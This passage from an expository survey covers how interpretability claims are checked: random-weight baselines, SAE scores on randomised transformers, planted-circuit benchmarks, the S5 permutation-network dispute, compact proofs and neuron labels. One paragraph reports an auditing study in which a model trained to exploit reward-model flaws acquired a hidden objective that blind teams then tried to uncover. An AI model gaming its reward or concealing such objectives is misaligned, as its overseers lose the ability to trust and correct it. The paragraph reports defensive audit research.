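A network or dataset used for such a comparison is called a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several and notes that they are useful for answering different questions.

| What the researchers randomise or replace | What remains | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The text and the network's architecture | Whether the result requires any training |
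| All the weights except the embeddings | What the model learned about individual tokens | Whether the later layers add anything |
| The weights of one block | Everything learned elsewhere | Whether the result depends on that block |
| The coordinates of the activations, by a random rotation | Everything a linear probe can read | Whether the result depends on individual neurons |
| The labels, by shuffling them | The whole trained network | Whether the analysis could fit arbitrary labels |
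| The final model, by an earlier checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Whether the result requires the later training |

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the invented example, one of the random networks has a probe accuracy of 0.74. Shuffling the sentiment labels should lower its accuracy to about 0.50, so this network would easily pass a test against shuffled labels. The test would correctly show that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network had learned anything, which only the comparison with random weights can address.

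A partly trained checkpoint is also a poor negative control, because it may already contain the mechanism. It is more useful for checking when the mechanism appears. If a mechanism produces a behaviour, the two should appear at about the same point in training, as happened with the linear mappings that Sutter and colleagues tested.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes are easy to criticize this way because researchers choose in advance what each probe is trained to detect. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features without labels, and the features often seem meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether features from networks with random weights would seem just as meaningful.

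They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

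For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and scored them automatically. One language model reads examples of text where a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. A scoring model is given new examples with certain tokens marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that this model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

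In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAE also rebuilt the activations of the randomised versions about as accurately as those of the trained model. The trained and randomised versions differed more clearly in the smallest model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automatic scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

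Randomising the weights had little effect on the scores. The control helps to explain why, because making the word representations inconsistent destroyed the scores. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is very easy to explain, and an SAE can find it even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may preserve, or even sharpen, sparse structure already present in the text, and they found some support for both possibilities in small artificial examples.

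They then used entropy to measure how many different tokens each feature responds to. A feature active on just one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised models. The control had high entropy at every layer because its features responded to many unrelated tokens. High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is abstract, but high entropy together with a good explanation score is better evidence than either one.

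Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. An earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, emphasized SAEs, while the current one focuses on the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments show. The study is a strong objection to using an average explanation score as evidence of learned computation, but a much weaker objection to a claim about a particular feature that is backed by causal evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites the study, examines the broader question of whether SAEs beat random baselines.

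### Mechanisms that researchers know completely

A method could avoid every false positive by never reporting anything, so researchers also need positive controls. The simplest are networks small enough to check by hand or by exhaustive search. The XOR network with 85 perfect circuits is one example. Researchers have found several incompatible explanations by exhaustive search even for random networks.

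*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an even smaller network to show how researchers can resolve redundancy like that of C1 and C2. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. When the researchers set everything outside a circuit to 0, three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it excludes the circuit with both components and leaves the two incomplete ones.

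One more experiment, setting A to 1 while X is 0, rules out the circuit with only B, because the network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

**Compiled networks** are somewhat larger. Tracr, which produced two of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, compiles programs written in RASP, a small language designed around the operations of a transformer. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these networks are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same neurons. A method could do well on them by exploiting the zeros.

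Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to carry out known circuits. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. They train with interchange interventions, penalising the network whenever a swap gives a different output from the same swap in the known circuit.

That penalty alone doesn't determine the mechanism. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and it adds up three components with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. The answer is always right because the last two cancel. Swapping the first component also gives the right result. With x = 1, inserting its value from a run with x = 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as it should. But inserting the second component's value from the same run gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the output should have stayed at 5. Gupta and colleagues added a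 second penalty, which applies whenever a swap outside the circuit changes the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs.

They then tested five methods for finding circuits on those 16 networks. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), a comparison that earlier work on ordinary networks had left undecided. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly in its basic form, but the variant that works in small steps rivalled ACDC. Planted circuits suit this kind of test because the researchers could count correct and incorrect components instead of debating which ablation to use.

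### Comparing planted and natural networks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on both kinds of network. It includes one network with a planted IOI circuit, trained much like InterpBench's, and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

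In the planted network, the score is the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. In the ordinary models nobody knows the true edges, so the researchers measure behaviour instead. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and calculate the normalised faithfulness f of each. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1:

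CMD = average of |1 − f| over all circuit sizes, from none of the edges to all of them

A CMD of 0 is best. CMD doesn't depend on a single cutoff for circuit size, but large circuits dominate it, since half of the range lies above 50% of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance with up to 1% of the edges and all of it from 2% upwards, its CMD would still be only about 0.015, as good as the leading methods. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is already about 325 edges. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence about the quality of circuits small enough for a person to study.

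The results for IOI were as follows. The labels in brackets give the replacement activations that the method used.

| Method | Planted circuit: ranking score (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP (from another input) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP (average) | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP (learned) | 0.77 | 0.30 |
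| EAP in small steps, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP in small steps, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, in small steps | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes, a method without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| A learned mask over the edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching was the best of the ten methods on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted circuit. The two columns rank the methods very differently. Their rank correlation is about 0, or about 0.35 without exact patching, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

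Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, which can give a misleading picture of what several edges do together. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because the CMD test replaces activations with those from another input and so favours methods that did the same during the search. EAP with average or learned replacements did badly on that test but was slightly better than ordinary EAP at finding the planted edges.

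The planted column is noisy too. Random scores should average 0.5 but averaged 0.44, so a difference like 0.71 against 0.78 may mean little. The column also comes from one network, and the ranking of methods may vary even among planted networks. Basic EAP did poorly on InterpBench's 16 networks, but here it did about as well as one of its small-step versions.

The latest results don't show whether new methods can recover a known circuit, because the methods were not scored on the planted one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The best new methods matched or slightly improved on the strongest baselines in many cases. One scored 0.02 (lower is better) for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits score 0.72. Another, which keeps only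 edges whose effect has the same sign across resampled data, did well nearly everywhere but scored 0.45 on Llama-3.1's simpler multiple-choice task, compared with 0.09 for basic EAP. So success on one natural network doesn't guarantee success on another, let alone on a planted one.

MIB also tests methods that look for the variables of a proposed algorithm, and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. When the variable was the position of the correct answer in the simpler multiple-choice task, accuracy at the best layer of Gemma-2 was 93% with DAS, 84% with selected neurons and 65% with selected SAE features. These results are a more direct problem for SAEs than their explanation scores on random networks, at least for variables that researchers have named in advance.

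Low scores are harder to interpret when nobody built the variable into the network. All the methods did badly at finding the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have missed the step, or that the model may add numbers without one. High scores can also mislead. In the 2025 competition, one team made large gains on this track with methods that included non-linear mappings. Because very flexible mappings can align an algorithm even with an untrained network, those gains need to be compared with results on a network with random weights before they count as progress.

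### Do results on planted mechanisms carry over?

There is some evidence that InterpBench's networks are realistic. Gupta and colleagues compared three networks on each of 11 tasks: a compiled network, one trained to carry out the planted circuit (the planted network), and one trained only to do the task (the ordinary network). When they ablated the components that ACDC had rejected, the planted network's accuracy tracked the ordinary network's more closely than the compiled network's did. Planted networks are therefore better stand-ins for ordinary networks than compiled ones are. But each ordinary network was also trained on just one small task.

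The planted networks should be easier to interpret than language models. Each does a single task, so it has too few features to force many of them to share neurons, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Their IOI network gives each step of a simplified circuit its own layer, whereas Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small involves 26 attention heads.

The training method also penalizes redundancy. If a backup component restored the original answer after a swap, the network's output would no longer match the known circuit's, and the penalty would rise. Training should therefore remove the kind of self-repair that makes ablation results in real language models hard to interpret. A method that finds every part of an InterpBench circuit may still miss the backup heads in GPT-2.

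Failing to find a planted circuit is more informative than finding one, though not decisive. If a method misses a simple planted circuit, the failure needs explaining, even if the method's circuits reproduce GPT-2's behaviour very well. The method may be finding edges that are enough for the behaviour but aren't the ones GPT-2 normally uses. A larger set of planted networks, some with deliberate backups and several tasks each, would show which failures matter.

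Auditing games are closer to a real investigation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which suggests it had acquired a general objective. Four teams who didn't know about this then investigated the model, and three discovered the objective.

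The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The known answer is an objective rather than a circuit, so finding it doesn't show that anyone correctly described the computation behind it. The game is also only a positive control, because the model does have a hidden objective. A team inclined to suspect every model of having one would do well, and including models without one would catch that mistake.

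## What happened when two studies explained the same network differently?

Lan and colleagues argue for auditing by citing a dispute over a network that learned its own mechanism, so nobody knew the right explanation in advance. The network is otherwise about as easy to study as a trained network can be, because its task has a complete mathematical theory and researchers can run the network on every possible input. Two groups still explained it differently, and each claimed a complete account backed by experiments.

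### The task and the network

A permutation is a rule for rearranging a fixed number of items. Starting from 12345, swapping the first and third items gives 32145, and reversing the row then gives 54123. Reversing first and then swapping gives 34521, so the result depends on the order in which the two permutations are applied.

There are 120 permutations of five items. Any two of them combine to give another of the 120, one leaves everything in place, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set whose members combine in this way a group, and they call this one S5. (Strictly, the result must also not depend on how one brackets three or more members.)

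The network takes two permutations, x and y, and has to output xy, the result of doing y and then x. There are 14,400 possible pairs. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron has a number l(x) for every possible x and a number r(y) for every possible y. It adds the two that apply and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative, an operation called ReLU. Each possible answer z then gets a score:

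score of z = bias(z) + sum over neurons of u(z) × ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

Here u(z) is the neuron's weight for answer z, and bias(z) is a constant. Each neuron is therefore described by three lists of 120 numbers, and the two groups disagreed about the pattern in those lists. They had trained separate networks with the same design. Later work found both patterns in every network examined, so differences between the networks probably didn't cause the disagreement.

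### The representation account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to every permutation, so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. The sign representation assigns the single number 1 to a permutation made from an even number of swaps and −1 to one made from an odd number. The standard representation of S5 uses 4 × 4 matrices. Both are among the seven irreducible representations of S5, which don't split into smaller representations.

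The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each answer z, multiply the result by the matrix for z⁻¹, the inverse of z, and add up the diagonal entries. This sum is called the trace.

score of z = trace of ρ(xy) ρ(z⁻¹)

The trace is largest when the two matrices cancel, which happens when z = xy. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of places where z and xy match, minus 1. If the right answer is 54123, it scores 5 − 1 = 4, while 54132 matches it in three places and scores 3 − 1 = 2.

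The traces for the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variation in the main network's scores. The matrices of these two representations also explained nearly all the variation in the lists for x and y. Of the 128 neurons, 7 used the sign representation, 119 used the standard one and 2 were never active.

Chughtai and colleagues also ran ablations and measured their effect on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A network that guesses evenly among 120 answers has a loss of about 4.8. Removing the part of the activations that matched the standard matrix for xy raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched only x or only y made no difference. Replacing the relevant activations with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%.

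The weakest part of the account was the multiplication in step 2. Only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons matched the matrix for xy, while most of the rest matched x or y separately. The ablations showed that the network depends on this 11.3%, but the account didn't explain how 119 neurons, each only adding two numbers and applying ReLU, produce a matrix product.

### The coset account

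Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the item in place 5 where it is. Combining each of these with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move that item to place 1. Five such cosets divide S5 into equal parts.

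On this account, a typical neuron helps to determine whether xy belongs to a particular coset. Suppose the coset contains the permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1. If y moves that item to place j, and x moves whatever is in place k to place 1, then the item reaches place 1 only if j = k. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron gives places 1 to 5 the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the number for k and subtracts the number for j:

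| j (where y moves the item) | k (the place that x moves to place 1) | Total | Output after ReLU | Does xy move the item to place 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 5 | −4 + 2 = −2 | 0 | No |

An active neuron rules the coset out, but an inactive one is ambiguous because ReLU turns negative totals into 0. The network therefore needs other neurons with the signs reversed. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting place and final place apply identifies the permutation.

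Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of permutations of six items. For each neuron they looked for the subgroup whose cosets best explained its values, using this score:

coset score = sum of the variances within each coset / overall variance

A score near 0 means the neuron has nearly the same value for every member of a coset. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below one millionth. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and accuracy stayed at 98% or more in the other two.

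They then tested the account by making changes whose effects it predicts. Reversing the signs of both l(x) and r(y) should not hurt accuracy, because a total of zero stays zero. Reversing just one should stop the two from cancelling. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed.

### Why the evidence didn't settle it

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted an explanation based on cosets equally well. If the network counts the cosets that contain both z and xy, it counts the places where they agree, and that number is the trace plus 1. Both accounts therefore predict that the scores will correlate with the traces, so the correlation doesn't favour either one. The ablations don't either, because the same activations matter in both accounts.

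They offered other evidence against the representation account. Apart from the sign representation, they found neither the matrices nor any multiplication of them in the network. Neurons that responded to the same coset had similar output weights (an average correlation of 81.4%), but neurons that responded to cosets of different, closely related subgroups did not (−0.2%), even though these neurons often used the same representation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of a negative total instead of discarding it, reduced the loss. The coset account predicts this because a neuron would then be inactive only when its total is zero.

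This shows the representation account was incomplete, but it doesn't establish the coset account. Lan and colleagues say the two studies can't be compared because of their methods. A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that each group found a real pattern in the neurons but relied mainly on tests that a network with either pattern would pass.

### How the neurons combine

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in all the networks they examined. Each neuron used one irreducible representation, and its values were constant on cosets. Neither pattern implies the other. For example, the trace of the standard matrices comes from a single representation but isn't constant on cosets.

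The coset account also allowed many choices of l(x) and r(y) that cancel in the right cases, including some that would make a poor network because they nearly cancel in the wrong cases too. It hardly restricted the output weights and didn't cover the bias.

The new account depends on what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ merely rearrange. This is easiest to picture for S4, the permutations of four items. Its 3 × 3 matrices can rotate or reflect a tetrahedron, and each of them moves corners onto corners, so the four corners form a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place in the row. The network's score is approximately a sum of terms of this form:

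score of z = − sum over all pairs (b, b′) of [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU(a · b − a · b′)

Here b and b′ each range over the whole ρ-set, and a is a fixed vector. The permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place exactly when z = xy.

In the standard representation, a · b is the number that the neurons assign to a place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The expression in square brackets compares b with the vector that x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves b′ to. If the vectors have length 1, the bracket is 1 when they are the same and −1/4 when they are different. When z is right, the two vectors are the same only if b = b′, and then the ReLU part is 0. When z is wrong, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves some place to one with a higher number, so the bracket is 1 where the ReLU part is positive, which lowers the score.

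For example, if x⁻¹zy⁻¹ swaps the places numbered 4 and 2, z scores 2.5 less than the right answer. If it swaps the places numbered 4 and −4, z scores 10 less. Both wrong answers agree with the right answer in three places, so the trace would be the same for both. This may be one reason the traces left about 15% of the variation in scores unexplained.

Each neuron handles one pair (b, b′), and some pairs have several neurons. This turns the coset account into a definite calculation, which requires at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs, the same numbers for the places in every neuron, and output weights that follow a fixed rule. An active neuron lowers the score of every answer that makes the move it checks for and slightly raises the scores of the others. The sum also replaces the unexplained matrix multiplication in the representation account.

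Wu and colleagues prove that a single list of a single neuron has both of the earlier patterns if and only if it has the new one. Their main contribution is therefore to explain how a neuron's three lists relate to each other and how the neurons work together.

The account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Across 50 networks, the standard representation appeared much more often than another representation that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons for the standard representation and 10² = 100 for the other. The representation with 6 × 6 matrices never appeared. It would need 20² = 400 neurons, and each network has only 128.

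### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a compact proof, a method that one of them, Jason Gross, helped introduce in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Such a proof guarantees that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. Running the network on every input gives the exact share but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a similar guarantee with less computation.

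The program that calculates the guarantee doesn't assume the explanation is true. Whatever explanation it receives, it must never return a figure above the network's real accuracy. A bad explanation can therefore make the guarantee useless but can't make it false. The program works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the margin, which is the right answer's score in the idealised network minus the highest wrong score.
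3. Find an upper bound on the distance between the two networks, which is the most that any wrong answer's score can change plus the most that the right answer's score can fall.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the distance.

Suppose that for one input the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 9 and the best wrong answer a score of 5, so the margin is 4. The program shows that each wrong score in the real network is within 1.2 of its score in the idealised network, and that the right score is at most 1.5 lower. These add up to a distance of 2.7, which is less than the margin. The right answer therefore scores at least 7.5 in the real network and every wrong answer scores at most 6.2, so the network must get this input right.

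If the limits were 2.5 and 2.0 instead, the distance would be 4.5. The right answer might then score as little as 7.0 and a wrong one as much as 7.5. The network may still give the right answer, but the proof can't count this input as correct. If 12,960 of the 14,400 inputs pass, the guaranteed accuracy is 90%.

The new account saves work in step 2. The scores of an idealised network that follows the formula depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so its margin is the same for every input and the program has to run it only once. An "explanation" that copied all the real weights would make the distance zero, but the program would have to run it on every input.

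Wu and colleagues applied three methods to 100 networks trained on S5:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (every input) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |

The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups of networks. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them (at least 95% for 45% of the networks) and 0% for most of the others.

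When the researchers inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many departed from the account, either because the vector a differed between neurons or because neurons were missing for some of the pairs. These departures affected 45% of the networks (the same figure as above, by coincidence). The average guarantee for the remaining 55% was 91.7%, which implies an average of about 0% for the networks that departed. The low guarantees therefore led the researchers to networks they didn't fully understand, although these networks still had both of the patterns found earlier.

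The times exclude the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran this search several times for each network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee. The result still holds because every guarantee is sound, but the threefold saving measures how much the explanation simplifies the check, not the overall time saved.

The account covers a smaller share of the networks trained on some other groups. The same departures affected 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the permutations of five items made from an even number of swaps. The researchers also couldn't get a useful guarantee about the loss, which would have covered the network's confidence as well as its choice of answer.

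### What a guarantee of 0% means

An accuracy guarantee of 0% is vacuous, because every network is at least 0% accurate. This result is only weak evidence against the coset account. The idealised coset networks did have positive margins, but the bound on their distance from the real networks was larger than those margins.

Turning an informal account into a proof requires assumptions about whatever the account leaves unspecified. For the coset account, Wu and colleagues assumed the worst case, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The large bias weakened the guarantees further, so they trained networks without one, but the guarantees were still vacuous. The coset account was also a rival to their own, and its supporters might have found a better proof.

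The result shows that this proof needed information the coset account didn't supply. It doesn't contradict the finding that the neurons are constant on cosets, which the researchers confirmed. They reported no separate figures for the representation account, but said they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to produce an idealised network that is close to the real one and also reduces the computation the check needs. But the guarantee applies only to the network tested, and it doesn't rule out another explanation that would do as well.

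### Repeating the interventions where there are no cosets

The coset account had passed all the intervention tests. To find out how strongly this supported the account, Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The table compares these networks' average accuracy with the earlier S5 results.

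| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for y only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

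Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups, although the noise damaged the addition networks much more. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both, from 0.0711 to 0.0045 for addition. Stander and colleagues had presented this as evidence for cosets, but the ρ-set formula predicts it too. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 terms cancel when summed over all the neurons. Switching to |t| therefore roughly doubles the activations, which lowers the loss of a network that is already nearly always right.

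The tests could have refuted the coset account. If reversing both signs had destroyed accuracy, the account would have been in serious trouble. But passing them meant little, because networks with a different mechanism passed them as well. For compact proofs the asymmetry runs the other way:

| Test | If the account passes | If the account fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention | Weak support, unless rival accounts predict a different result | Strong evidence against it, if it clearly predicted the result |
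| Compact proof | Strong support from a tight guarantee | Weak evidence against it, because the proof may be at fault |

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks for modular addition use "approximate cosets", which play a similar role to exact ones. If so, the two groups of networks may have given similar results because they work in partly similar ways. The interventions would then be somewhat more informative than they appear, but they still could not distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

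### Later work on the task

A mathematical proof now supports part of what researchers had found by inspecting the weights. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar network that squares each total instead of applying ReLU. They proved that, from almost any random starting point, training makes each neuron settle on a single irreducible representation, plus its complex conjugate if that is different. Each of the neuron's three lists then depends on a matrix built from just two vectors, and each of these matrices is proportional to a product involving the other two. Wu and colleagues had seen a closely related structure in their networks.

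The proof assumes that the network trains on every pair of inputs, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on 40% of them. Also, He and colleagues fully describe how the neurons combine only for groups in which the order of the two members doesn't matter, which excludes S5. Their result therefore gives good support to the claims about single neurons, but doesn't confirm the ρ-set account of the whole network.

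Knowing the general algorithm also isn't enough to tell which version a particular network has learned. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the representations a network learns vary with the random seed, and that researchers still find out which ones it has learned only after training. Two networks with equally low training loss can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Can compact proofs work for larger models?

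The first compact proofs were for an even simpler task, finding the largest of a few numbers with a one-layer attention-only transformer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* found that better explanations gave guarantees that were tighter or took less computation to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. The early work also found that the main obstacle to proofs for larger models is that small unexplained errors compound.

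*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how this happens in a network with many layers:

error bound after this layer = K × error bound after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and about 102 after ten. The real error may be far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

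Researchers also had to write each proof by hand. The same study outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to describe many layers. The method's idealised calculation treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, so the proof has to count the influence of all the other features as error.

In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. But the researchers could obtain useful bounds only within a single MLP layer. They suggest that dividing up the calculation differently could reduce the error. The earlier study on compact proofs suggested replacing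 worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

Changing the model is another option. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used automated solvers to check precise claims about circuits, such as whether a circuit gives the same answers as the full model on a limited task. This worked for small models that close quotation marks and match brackets. Directly finding and then verifying a circuit did not work in a model the size of GPT-2. Somani instead removed that model's LayerNorm steps and replaced the attention heads he kept with short programs. One rebuilt circuit, for quotation marks, passed the check with just three connections. By contrast, a circuit extracted from the model for identifying bracket types matched the model exactly only when the circuit included all 144 heads. The successful proof therefore applies to a mechanism he built and leaves open how the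 original model closes quotation marks.

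## How can a claim about what a neuron or feature means be checked?

Each input to the permutation networks had only 120 possible values, so researchers could record a neuron's response to every possible input and look for a pattern. Nobody can do this for a language model, because there are too many possible texts. A claim such as "this neuron detects cars" therefore rests on a sample of text, and usually on the small part of the sample where the neuron was most active.

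### How researchers make and score a label

To label a neuron, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and pick out the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. A language model then generates a short description from these passages, as in Heap and colleagues' study of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. To score a label, they gave GPT-4 the label and some further text and had it guess the neuron's activation on each token, a test called simulation. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 for perfect guesses and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the activations.

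Detection, the kind of test Heap and colleagues used, is easier because the language model only has to judge whether the neuron fires, meaning its activation passes some threshold.

Different labellers can describe the same examples differently. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of neurons and features, lists several labels for one SAE feature in the language model Qwen3-32B. One labeller wrote "the impact, the most, the risks". Another wrote that the feature detects very common words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". A sentence like "the dog is asleep" might help test which label fits better, since it contains the common words but nothing like an impact or a risk.

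### Four ways for a label to be wrong

Suppose a neuron is labeled "cars". It may also fire on text unrelated to cars, or fail to fire on much of the text about cars. Its weak activations may follow a different pattern from its strong ones, and changing the neuron may not affect what the model writes about cars. A good result on one of these points is only weak evidence about the others.

Two standard measures cover the first two:

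precision = firings to which the label applies / all firings

recall = firings to which the label applies / all cases to which the label applies

Both depend on how active a neuron has to be before it counts as firing. Suppose a researcher tests the "cars" neuron on 10,000 passages, of which 200 are about cars:

| Threshold for firing | Passages where the neuron fires | Of these, about cars | Precision | Recall |
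|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 90 | 90% | 45% |
| Low | 400 | 160 | 40% | 80% |

At the high threshold the label looks accurate, but the neuron fails to fire on more than half of the passages about cars. Lowering the threshold adds 300 firings, only 70 of them on passages about cars. Someone who read only the 20 strongest examples would probably find a car in every one and notice neither problem.

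The blog Astral Codex Ten describes this kind of disappointment with SAE features. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

Low precision among weak activations matters only if the network uses them, so settling the third point requires interventions. Researchers can ablate only the weak activations, or only the strong ones, and see which the model depends on.

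A neuron's label is usually based on the inputs that activate it, so its effect needs a separate test. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and the passages that activate the neuron don't show what that vector does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", whether the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about the Gospel writer John. The automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John.

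This neuron acts through negative activations, which add the reverse of its vector. In many newer models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two sides, called poles, may do different things.

### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

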